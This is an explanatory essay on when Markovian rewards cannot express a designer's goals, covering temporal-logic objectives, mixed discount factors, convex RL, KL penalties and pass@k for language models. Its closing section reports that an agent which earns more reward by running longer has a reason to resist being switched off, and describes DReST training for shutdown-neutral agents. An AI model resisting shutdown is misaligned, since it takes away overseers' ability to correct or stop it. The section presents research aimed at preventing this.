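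A designer who wants a goal reached "eventually" may still care how long it takes. Someone who takes "eventually" literally would prefer certain arrival in a thousand years to a 90% chance of arriving today. Most designers would accept some risk to avoid such a delay, and a discount can express that preference. But they often choose γ to make training work, and that value may have little to do with how much they mind waiting.

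### Visiting A again and again

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets a designer state goals about time directly. Computer scientists first used it to check whether systems behave as specified. A formula combines facts about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula is true or false for an infinite trajectory, and a policy's value is the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true.

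In LTL, the rover's goal is "eventually base", and the coffee task is "eventually (coffee and eventually office)". If a guard robot must keep returning to A, its goal is "always eventually A", meaning that at every moment another visit to A lies ahead. LTL goals belong to a wider class called ω-regular objectives, which are all the conditions on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check. The automaton for "always eventually A" must enter a particular state infinitely often to accept a sequence.

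Suppose the guard robot has two speeds. At high speed it is at A on every step, but after each step it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good. At low speed it visits A once every 100 steps and never breaks down. High speed always ends in a breakdown, so it achieves the goal with probability 0, while low speed achieves it with probability 1. Yet with a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is about 50 at high speed and about 1.6 at low speed.

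The limit-average reward, an alternative to discounting, is the average reward per step as the length of the run goes to infinity. High speed then scores 0, because the robot makes only finitely many visits, and low speed scores 0.01. The limit average also works for the rover if combined with memory. A machine gives a reward of 0 until the rover arrives and 1 on every step afterwards. A successful run averages 1 however long the trip took, so the fast route scores 0.9 and the sure route scores 1. For a goal such as "always avoid the fire", the machine gives 1 on every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

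However, averaging the visits to A can still favor the wrong option. Suppose the guard robot has a third option, which fails immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the robot at A forever. This option averages 0.9 visits to A per step and low speed averages only 0.01, but low speed is better because it is certain to succeed. The average depends on how often the robot visits A, but the goal requires only that the visits never stop.

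Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only whether the robot is at A can avoid this problem in every environment. Always being at A must earn a higher average reward than never being there, by some margin. If the gaps between visits are long enough, the average for returning to A forever falls close to the average for never being there. An option like the third one, which keeps the robot at A forever with a probability slightly below 1, then earns a higher expected average.

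### Average reward with memory

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if it also took the environment's states and actions into account. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. For every ω-regular objective, they construct a reward machine for which any policy that maximizes the limit-average reward also maximizes the probability of achieving the objective. The construction doesn't require the transition probabilities.

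They also show that memory is necessary, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. Every successful run ends with the car staying put forever, and a limit average ignores all rewards before that point. A Markovian reward therefore gives a successful run the same average as a run in which the car never leaves. A machine that records whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one visit can give a reward of 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

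The general construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are:

1. Run an automaton for the objective alongside the environment, so that each combined state consists of a state of the environment and a state of the automaton.
2. Find groups of combined states in which the agent can stay forever while achieving the objective.
3. Within each group, fix one action per state so that the agent keeps returning to every state in the group.
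4. Give 1 per step while the agent is in such a group and follows the fixed actions. If it departs from them, give 0 from then on.

Without the fixed actions, the agent might enter a suitable group and then stop making progress. For example, a guard robot could stand still next to A. With them, a robot that visits A every 100 steps earns 1 on every step, just like one that is always there. Low speed now scores 1 and the unreliable third option scores 0.9, which are their probabilities of success.

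If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record each new transition and update the groups accordingly. This can make the machine exponentially large. For the petrol example, with two environment states, two actions and three automaton states, the definition allows 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) records, although almost none can occur. If the designer does know which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

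The result preserves the best policies, but not necessarily the ranking of the others. Subramani and colleagues apply the stricter standard of full rankings and find that LTL, discounted reward machines and Markovian limit-average rewards can each express tasks that the other two can't.

### Which of these goals can an agent learn?

Even if the optimal policy for a reward is the right one, the agent has to find it by trial and error. A standard requirement is that learning be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any ε and δ, the agent must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This number may not depend on the transition probabilities, since the agent doesn't know them.

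In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL goal meets this requirement if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. "Reach the base within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the base" and "always avoid the fire" are not. Goals that are not finitary fail the requirement even if the agent can jump to any state and try any action there.

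Their explanation uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions is right. The right action leads to the goal with probability p, and the wrong one leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. An agent that always chooses the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always chooses the wrong action never does. But until the agent moves, it can only guess which environment it is in. If p is one in a million, it has only about a 1% chance of moving in 10,000 samples.

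To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this example, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose sharply as p fell.

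A discounted reward avoids this difficulty because it gives almost no weight to events in the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving and p equal to one in a million, the right action is worth only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess reduces the expected return very little. Discounting therefore makes the goal learnable with a guarantee, though it also distorts the meaning of "eventually".

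The theorem is about the worst case, and designers can sometimes avoid it. They can set a deadline, which makes the goal finitary, and many real tasks have one anyway. They can also assume a lower limit on the transition probabilities, which rules out environments where p is extremely small. Yang and colleagues also mention an algorithm that returns the best guarantee it can reach in the time available, although that guarantee may be worthless. Alur and colleagues independently prove that safety goals such as "always avoid the fire" aren't PAC-learnable, but they point out that existing algorithms often work well in practice. They suggest that realistic environments may have structure that the theory leaves out.

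A weaker guarantee holds for all LTL and ω-regular goals. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems on the product of the environment and their reward machine. Round k uses a discount of 1 − 1/k and permits an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every successful round returns a policy that is exactly optimal. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round, and no bound on the waiting time can hold for every environment.

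Most practical methods still use discounting and reset the environment at regular intervals during training. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that resets are poorly suited to goals about infinite trajectories, and presents a method that learns from average rewards in one continuing run. The method covers only "absolute liveness" goals, which the agent can still achieve whatever has happened so far. "Visit A again and again" qualifies, but "always avoid the fire" doesn't, because an agent that enters the fire once has failed for good and, without resets, can't try again. In the paper's benchmarks, the method outperformed competing methods based on discounting. The paper also shows how to give an absolute liveness goal lexicographic priority over an ordinary average reward.

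## Adding goals with different time horizons

The simplest way to combine two goals is to add their rewards. If both rewards have the same discount factor, the sum is also a Markovian reward, as in the section on constraints and priorities. But some goals lose value with delay faster than others. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give the example of a manufacturer whose costs fall at unrelated rates as technology and production methods improve. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets each objective have its own discount factor, but notes that most of the literature assumes the factors are equal.

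Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. Option x earns 1 towards a goal with a discount factor of 0.5, and option y earns 0.8 towards a goal with a discount factor of 0.9. The designer wants to maximize the sum of the two discounted returns.

| Step at which the agent chooses | Value of x | Value of y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | x |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | y |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.648 | y |

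The agent has the same options in the same state each time, but the right choice depends on when it gets there. No single Markovian reward can make switching better than always choosing the same option. A delay of t steps multiplies the values of both options by γᵗ, so it never changes which is larger. A transition-dependent discount doesn't help, because the discounts applied before the choice also scale both values equally.

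If half of all runs start at the choice and half start one step before it, the best policy takes x in the runs that start at the choice and y in the others, and averages 0.86. A stationary policy averages at most 0.76, by always taking y. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves more generally that when rewards have different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy that comes close to the best, even if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy can randomise.

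The problem can also affect the ranking of stationary policies. Suppose an agent takes either a short road of one step or a long road of two, and both lead to the same choice between x and y. Goal x is worth 2, discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step, and goal y is worth 1, discounted by 0.9. After the short road, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.9. After the long road, x is worth 0.5 and y is worth 0.81. No Markovian reward ranks x above y after the short road and below it after the long one. A Markovian reward can still make the best of the four policies, the short road followed by x, the only optimal one.

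In terms of occupancy measures, each discount factor gives a policy a different one. The combined value is

J(π) = R₁ · m₁(π) + R₂ · m₂(π),

where m₁ counts visits with a discount of 0.5 and m₂ counts them with a discount of 0.9. With a shared discount, m₁ and m₂ would be equal and the two rewards would merge into R₁ + R₂.

### One goal, two rates of delay

Even a single set of preferences may not fit one fixed discount. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

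| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down after one step | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

On both upper paths, the first step of delay lowers the value by 10. With a fixed γ, each further step lowers it by γ times as much as the one before, so delaying forever lowers it by 10/(1 − γ). Staying forever is then worth 80 − 10/(1 − γ) on the middle path and 70 − 10/(1 − γ) on the high path, or −20 and −30 when γ = 0.9. The middle path is worth 10 more than the high path whatever γ is, but the designer prefers the high path by 50.

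The preferences make sense if delay matters differently on the two paths. Pitis fits them with a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path and 0.875 for each step on the middle path. The penalties for waiting on the high path then run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and add up to 20. On the middle path they shrink more slowly and add up to 80.

To argue that such preferences can be rational, Pitis shows that they satisfy seven axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility. The others require that policies that lead to identical behaviour are equally good, that the agent's ranking of plans doesn't change once it has taken the action that comes before them (dynamic consistency), and that changes to a plan matter less and less the further ahead they are. If the preferences also don't depend on the past, the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π is

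U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

The discount Γ can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 if the agent still discounts in the long run. In one variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slides down to the middle path half the time. A discount of 1.2 for that action still gives a finite utility of 182.5.

The cliff example shows that a Markovian reward can fail to reproduce a full ranking. Pitis also proves that for every fixed γ, exactly one Markovian reward has optimal values that match the true utilities. On the cliff, an agent that maximises this reward jumps down at once, which is the correct choice. The designer is therefore worse off only if training ends with a suboptimal policy. The utilities are invented, so the example shows that rational preferences can take this form, but not that anyone's do.

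### Why two discount factors cannot merge into one

A discount of the form Γ(s, a) is flexible, but it still applies a single number to everything that follows the action. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that this is too little for combining goals with different discount factors. The argument first appeared in a workshop paper by Pitis et al. (2022), *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*. Its main premises are:

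- Each goal ranks gambles by expected utility, is dynamically consistent and doesn't depend on the past. Goal i therefore has its own Markovian reward rᵢ and discount factor γᵢ.
- The combined preference meets the same conditions, so it has a reward r and a discount Γ.
- If every goal is indifferent between two options, the combined preference is indifferent too. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

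By Harsanyi's theorem, which appeared earlier in connection with weighted sums, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, V = w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, apart from a constant that we can set to zero. Now let the agent take an action and then follow some policy Π. Writing Vᵢ(Π) for the expected value of what follows under goal i, we can calculate the combined value in two ways:

Σᵢ wᵢ[rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ(Π)] = r + Γ · Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(Π).

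Moving the terms that depend on Π to the left gives

Σᵢ wᵢ(γᵢ − Γ)Vᵢ(Π) = r − Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

The right-hand side is the same for every Π. If the agent has enough options to change the values of the goals independently, the left-hand side can stay constant only if every coefficient wᵢ(γᵢ − Γ) is zero. Every goal with a non-zero weight must then have the discount factor Γ. In our example, Γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9, so the combined preference can meet all the conditions only if one of the goals has zero weight.

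The designer has to give up at least one premise. Pareto indifference is hard to reject, because a combined preference that violates it ranks one option above another even when every goal ranks them equally. Pitis gives up the premise that the combined preference doesn't depend on the past.

### Weights that change over time

Pitis's repair is to carry one extra number per goal, its current weight, and update it after every step by

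new wᵢ = old wᵢ · γᵢ / Γ.

The reward at each step is the sum of the goals' rewards, each multiplied by its current weight. After t steps, the weight of goal i is its starting weight times (γᵢ/Γ)ᵗ. The combined discount multiplies this by Γᵗ, so goal i's reward is scaled by its starting weight times γᵢᵗ, as the designer wanted.

In the opening example, let both weights start at 1 and let Γ = 0.9. After one step, the weight of y's goal is still 1 and the weight of x's goal is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Option x is now worth 0.56 and y is worth 0.8, so the agent takes y.

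Since Γ cancels, the repair doesn't determine it, and Pitis doesn't specify a value. The choice can still affect a learning algorithm. With Γ = 0.5, the weight of y's goal would grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step. Setting Γ to the largest of the discount factors avoids this.

If each goal's discount is constant, the weights depend only on the time, so the state can include a step counter instead of them. Feinberg and Shwartz show that adding this counter turns the problem into a standard one with a single discount. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for environments whose transition probabilities and discounts change over time: some deterministic policy is optimal, though its action can depend on the time as well as the state. If the discounts depend on the transitions, a step counter is no longer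 enough, because two histories of equal length can lead to different weights.

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that, after a certain step, no longer depends on the time. The clock can stop at that step. In the opening example this happens at step 1, after which y is always better. The number of steps the clock must count depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't set it in advance.

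Under the repair, the goals with the highest discount factor eventually dominate. If two goals have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, the first loses half its relative weight about every 77 steps and has about 0.01% of it left after 1,000 steps. This weighting is right only if the discount factors reflect how much the designer cares about each goal at later dates.

### Replanning with today's weights

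A designer could instead reset the weights at every step. The agent would then compare its options as if the run had just begun, and would need no memory. In the opening example, it would take x whenever it reached the choice.

This gives up dynamic consistency, and the results can be bad. Pitis calls the danger the "Procrastinator's Peril". Here is an example with the same structure. Each day an agent can play or start a long project. A day of play is worth 1.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Starting the project is worth 10, has a discount factor of 0.9 and ends the days of play. The agent's plans have these values on the first day:

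| Plan | Value from play | Value from the project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start today | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Start tomorrow | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Start in two days | 2.25 | 8.1 | 10.35 |
| Start in three days | 2.63 | 7.29 | 9.92 |
| Never start | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best plan is to play today and start tomorrow. But an agent that resets its weights faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again and plans to start the day after. It does this every day and never starts, which is the worst plan in the table.

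An agent that updates its weights follows its plan. Viewed from the first day, starting on the second day is worth 9, while playing for another day and then starting is worth 0.75 + 8.1 = 8.85.

An agent that replans can avoid this outcome if it predicts its own later choices. Suppose it expects that, if it doesn't start today, it will put the project off for three days. Waiting is then worth 9.92, so it starts today. Such an agent never delays by more than two days, but it still may not carry out the plan it likes best.

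Algorithms with several discount factors can replan like this without their designers intending it. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) presents a version of Q-learning that gives each objective its own discount factor, so that short-term and long-term rewards keep their separate horizons. An agent that learns a separate value for each objective and always adds them with the same weights chooses by today's weights at every step. When half the runs in the opening example start one step early, such an agent averages 0.75, which is worse than always taking y.

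### Serving people who differ in patience

Economists found the same conflict in choices made for groups. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study people with different discount factors who share one stream of consumption. They conclude that any method of combining the people's preferences must be time-inconsistent if it is Pareto efficient (it never passes over an option that would be better for everyone) and no single person dictates the result. They also show that adding up the people's utilities creates a bias towards the present. For example, if two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and count equally, their average weight on consumption is 0.7 after one step and 0.53 after two. The first step of delay lowers the weight by 30%, but the second lowers it by only 24%.

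In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of others showed such a bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. This is evidence about how people choose for a group, not about how an artificial agent should.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that inconsistency follows only if the group must also be time-invariant, meaning it ranks future streams the same way at every date. They prove that a group that weighs its members' utilities can be time-consistent if each member's weight shrinks in proportion to that member's discount factor, which is also Pitis's rule. If the weights stay fixed, the group is time-invariant but can reverse its plans. When the members' discount factors differ and at least two members always count, the group can't be both time-consistent and time-invariant.

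Millner and Heal describe the twins Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A time-consistent planner gives each sister half and never needs to revisit the split. A time-invariant planner returns after ten years and finds that Ada has spent her share much faster. If this planner applies the original equal weights to what is left, Bertha has to give Ada some of the money she saved. Millner and Heal conclude that time invariance is often a poor rule within a group, though it may describe decisions that span generations better.

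Pitis's example of a household robot that serves Alice and Bob raises the same choice, but the twins are an easier case because Ada has already enjoyed her money by the time her weight falls. A robot may have done little for its less patient owner by then. Shrinking weights also depend on a starting date, and Millner and Heal note that a time-consistent group behaves as if time had a fixed origin. Two robots with the same owners and the same starting weights could therefore make different choices today because one has been running longer.

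## Randomising, exploring and staying close to a reference policy

Some goals concern how an agent spreads its behaviour over options. A robot that maps a building should visit all the rooms, and an agent that imitates a driver should turn left about as often as the driver does.

A standard measure of spread is entropy. In the environment with one state and two actions, a policy that chooses a with probability p has entropy

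H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 for "always a" and "always b", 0.61 for p = 0.3, and highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69. A designer who wants maximum entropy therefore wants only the even mix, but no Markovian reward can make it the only optimal policy.

### Convex reinforcement learning

In convex reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a function F of the occupancy measure and asks for the policy that maximises it. It is convenient to multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1, and to call the result d. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case F(d) = R · d, which is linear. If F is concave, as entropy is, a mixture of two policies can score higher than either of them. (The name comes from the equivalent problem of minimising the convex function −F.)

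Imitation fits this form too. The designer records how often an expert makes each transition and minimises the distance between the expert's frequencies and the agent's. If the expert chooses a in 70% of steps, the best policy is p = 0.7. The constrained problems from the section on priorities also belong to this class.

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) ask what an agent should learn in an environment with no reward yet. One of their answers is to visit the states as evenly as possible, which is different from choosing actions evenly. Suppose one door leads to room L and another to a corridor, which leads to rooms M and N. An agent that picks doors uniformly at random ends up in L half the time and in M and N a quarter of the time each. To visit the three rooms equally, it has to choose L with probability 1/3.

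Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities, as Hazan and colleagues show with an environment of six states. Here is an example of the same kind. An agent moves left or right twice and ends in one of three rooms, depending on how many times it moved right. Two different policies reach each room with probability 1/3:

- Go left first with probability 1/3. After a left move, go left again. After a right move, choose evenly.
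- Go left first with probability 2/3. After a left move, choose evenly. After a right move, go right again.

Although both policies are perfect, averaging their action probabilities gives an imperfect policy, which reaches each outer room with probability 3/8 and the middle room with probability 1/4. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the start to choose one of the two policies and follows it throughout, it still reaches each room with probability 1/3. In a known environment, it is therefore easier to find the best occupancy measure first and then work out the policy from it.

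### A reward that keeps changing

Zahavy and colleagues called their paper *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, but they agree that no fixed reward is enough, for the same reason that a fixed Lagrange multiplier wasn't: the best policy may have to randomise. Their claim is that an algorithm for ordinary rewards can solve the problem if the reward changes during training. In one version, each round has three steps:

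1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Set the reward for each transition to the rate at which F would rise if the agent made that transition more often.
3. Train an ordinary agent on this reward and add its policy to the average.

For entropy, the reward for action a is −ln p − 1, where p is the average share of a so far. The rarer action therefore earns more. If the first policy chooses a with probability 0.9, training goes as follows:

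| Round | Share of a so far | Reward for a | Reward for b | New policy | New share of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.89 | 1.30 | Always b | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.40 | Always a | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.00 | Always b | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.26 | −0.36 | Always a | 0.58 |

The average share approaches 0.5, although every new policy is deterministic. A designer who deploys only the latest policy gets an agent that always does the same thing. To get the even mix, the designer must either keep the old policies and pick one at random for each run, or calculate a stationary policy with the same average occupancy.

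Zahavy and colleagues set up a game between the agent and an opponent that chooses the rewards. If both use suitable learning algorithms, the gap between the average policy and the best one shrinks at a rate of 1/√K or faster, where K is the number of rounds.

Hazan and colleagues had already proved a similar guarantee for exploration. Their bound for entropy is very conservative. With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, it is about 25 million rounds. In the two-action example, the average is within 0.04 of the maximum from the first round onwards. The designer also has to estimate how often the agent visits each state, which is hard in a large environment. Some of Zahavy and colleagues' sample bounds omit this step because they assume that the opponent can already set suitable rewards.

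For imitation, the changing reward for each action can be the expert's frequency of choosing it minus the agent's. If the expert chose a in 70% of steps and the agent has chosen it in 50%, the agent earns 0.2 for a and −0.2 for b. GAIL, a popular imitation method, uses a related approach. It trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's.

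Another method, DIAYN, trains several policies to behave so differently that a classifier can tell them apart. Zahavy and colleagues show that DIAYN maximises the same objective that GAIL minimises. Since maximising a convex function is not a convex problem, their guarantee covers GAIL's objective but not DIAYN's.

The changing rewards serve to optimise F, but the designer still has to specify F. "Reward is enough" is therefore true of the training algorithm but not of specifying the goal, at least if "reward" means one fixed Markovian function.

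### Even in every run, or even on average?

A robot that searches a building after an earthquake has to cover all the rooms in one run. If it picks a room at random and stays there, it searches only that room, even though this policy would cover every room equally over many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual objective, F(d), gives both behaviours the same value, because d is an average over infinitely many runs. If only one run matters, the agent should maximise the expected value of F for the frequencies in that run.

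In the two-action environment with runs of two steps and no discounting, three policies have the same average behaviour but very different single runs:

| Policy | Entropy of average behaviour | Average entropy of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at the start and repeat that action | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Choose a, then b | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With an ordinary reward the distinction doesn't matter, because the expected value of a linear function equals the function of the expected value. With other functions the loss can be large. Mutti and colleagues prove an upper bound on it proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so the loss may matter most when n is small. One of their examples is a robot that trains in a simulator and then acts once in the real world.

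The experiments compared the two objectives in three small environments, judging the agent by a single run each time. In a six-step exploration test, the policy designed for a single run always visited the three states equally often. The policy designed for infinitely many runs chose actions at random in all three states and sometimes visited them unevenly. In a 12-step imitation test, the single-run policy matched the expert's frequencies exactly every time, while the other sometimes missed them. The single-run policy also did significantly better in a test where the agent moved between safe and risky investments and had to avoid bad outcomes.

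In all three tests, the best policy for one run was deterministic and used memory. This suggests putting the whole history in the state and giving no reward until the last step, when the reward is F of the frequencies in the run. Mutti and colleagues also give this solution. The reward is Markovian on the larger state, but the number of histories grows exponentially, which is the usual drawback.

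"Explore evenly" can mean exploring evenly within each run or on average across runs, and a Markovian reward can't express either. The first goal depends on history, like fetching coffee before going to the office, so a reward can express it once the state includes memory of what has happened. The second depends on the policy's probabilities, like playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, so adding memory doesn't help.

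### Language models remember everything

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is usually the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Each state can be reached in only one way, so the environment is a tree, like the one in which a designer could express any attitude to risk.

Any score of a finished answer can then be written as a Markovian reward. The designer gives a reward of 0 for every token except the last, gives the score as the reward for the last token, and applies no discounting. The task "write the whole answer in French or the whole answer in English" resembles the task of always moving in one direction, which no Markovian reward could express when the state was only the robot's cell. For a language model, a score of 1 for answers entirely in French or entirely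 in English, and 0 for all others, expresses the task.

The other problem remains when users ask the model to toss a coin and the designer wants heads half the time. As in the two-action environment, no score can make the even split the only optimum. Subramani and colleagues show that scoring whole trajectories also cannot express the goal of producing a particular trajectory with at least a given probability, such as 0.5, and being indifferent to any increase above that. A score that favours the trajectory makes a higher probability better even above the threshold.

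*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models fail to sample from relatively simple distributions. When asked to generate a multiple-choice question, for example, they strongly favour the letter C. The most capable models in the study could turn samples from one standard distribution into samples from another, which is a deterministic calculation, so their difficulty lay in generating the random numbers.

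The designer can get round this problem by including a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, then giving a reward of 1 for "heads" when the number is below 0.5 and for "tails" otherwise. This ordinary reward has a deterministic optimal policy that produces heads half the time across prompts. The randomness now comes from the environment, so the method works only if the designer can supply it.

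### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

During training, developers usually penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, the reference policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 only if the two are identical.

Suppose answer a has a reward of 1, answer b has a reward of 0, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training maximises

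p − [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)].

The slope of this expression is 1 − ln p + ln(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives p/(1 − p) = e, so

p = e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

The slope falls as p rises, so this is the only maximum. It scores 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.31 for "always a". Without the penalty, "always a" would be best.

The same calculation works for any number of answers. With reference probabilities q(y), rewards r(y) and a penalty weight β, the best policy chooses answer y with a probability proportional to

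q(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

A designer can therefore make any mixture the only optimum, as long as the mixture and the reference policy both give every answer some probability. If the reference policy says "heads" 90% of the time and β = 1, a reward about 2.2 higher for "tails" than for "heads" makes the even split optimal, because 0.1 · exp(2.2) ≈ 0.9. The designer has to know the reference probabilities to calculate this difference.

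The formula also shows that a KL penalty doesn't create variety. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference policy. If one was 99 times as likely as the other under the reference policy, it still is under the best policy after training. When rewards differ, a small β removes nearly all the spread. In the first example, β = 0.1 gives p ≈ 0.99995.

None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, because the penalty changes whenever the policy changes, so it isn't a Markovian reward. It can look like an ordinary reward in practice, because an algorithm can add it to the reward for each token, as −β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for that token and the reference model's.

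Subramani and colleagues study a general version called regularised reinforcement learning. The designer subtracts a term from the reward, and this term can be any function of the agent's action probabilities in its current state. An entropy bonus is one example. This approach can express tasks that reward machines, linear temporal logic and limit-average rewards can't, but each of those methods can express tasks that this one can't. A designer who wants both randomness and memory has to combine methods.

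### Several tries at the same question

Programmers often ask a language model for several solutions and keep one that passes their tests. The natural measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent tries is correct. Training that scores each answer separately maximises pass@1, which can lead to a different policy from maximising pass@k.

Suppose a question is ambiguous, so that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and otherwise B is. If the model answers A with probability p, one try succeeds with probability

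0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest when the model always answers A. Two independent tries both fail if A is right and both say B, or if B is right and both say A. They succeed with probability

1 − 0.6(1 − p)² − 0.4p².

Setting the slope to zero gives 1.2(1 − p) = 0.8p, so the best p is 0.6:

| Share of A | Success with one try | Success with two tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
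| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A model that always answers A gains nothing from a second try. Compared with that model, the best policy for two tries is 8 percentage points less likely to succeed on the first try but 16 points more likely to succeed at least once. As the number of tries k grows, the best share of A moves towards one half. With ten tries it is about 0.51, and the model then almost always succeeds at least once, while a model that always answers A still succeeds 60% of the time.

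Pass@2 is a concave function of the answer probabilities, so a changing reward can optimise it. The slope above implies that the reward for a correct answer should be proportional to the chance that the other try fails. This gives 0.6 · 2(1 − p) for answer A and 0.4 · 2p for answer B. At p = 0.6 both equal 0.48, so the reward favours neither answer.

The example depends on the ambiguity. If a question has one known right answer and the model gives it with probability c, pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. This rises with c, so for any single question pass@k and pass@1 favour the same policies, and the best policy always gives the right answer. The two objectives can still favour different policies when training has to trade accuracy on one question for accuracy on another. The slope of pass@k with respect to c is k(1 − c)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 10, this is about 9.1 when the model gets a question right 1% of the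 time and practically zero when it gets it right 90% of the time. Training for pass@10 therefore concentrates on hard questions, whereas training for pass@1 gives the same weight to the same increase in c on any question.

A designer may not need randomness if the tries don't have to be independent. A model that sees its first answer can write A and then B, and one of them is always right. The score for the pair is an ordinary reward, because both answers are part of one text. Independent tries are easier to run in parallel, though, and two long answers may not fit in one text.

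### Random choice and shutdown

An agent may also need to randomise for safety. If an agent can get more reward by running for longer, it has a reason to resist being switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good ten-step run to a bad one, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step run. When it can choose how long to run, it should choose at random.

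Agents are judged on usefulness, which is how well they pursue their goal given the length of the run, and neutrality, which is how randomly they choose between lengths. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each length, so training has to favour that even mix over every other.

Their reward function, DReST, does this by looking at earlier episodes. It pays less when the agent repeats a length it has already chosen. Suppose, as a simplified version, that an agent plays two episodes, each long or short. Each pays 1, but the second pays only 0.9 if its length is the same as the first. An agent that chooses "long" with probability p expects a total of

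2 − 0.1[p² + (1 − p)²].

The total is 1.9 if the agent always chooses the same length, and it reaches its only maximum, 1.95, at p = 0.5. As with pass@2, the total is quadratic in p because it depends on two choices at once.

The reward also has to measure success relative to what is achievable in a run of that length. Suppose a long run offers six coins and a short one three. If the agent gets a reward of 1 per coin, the 10% discount for repeating a length is too small to matter, and the agent always chooses the long run. If the reward is the fraction of available coins collected, a perfect run of either length gets a reward of 1.

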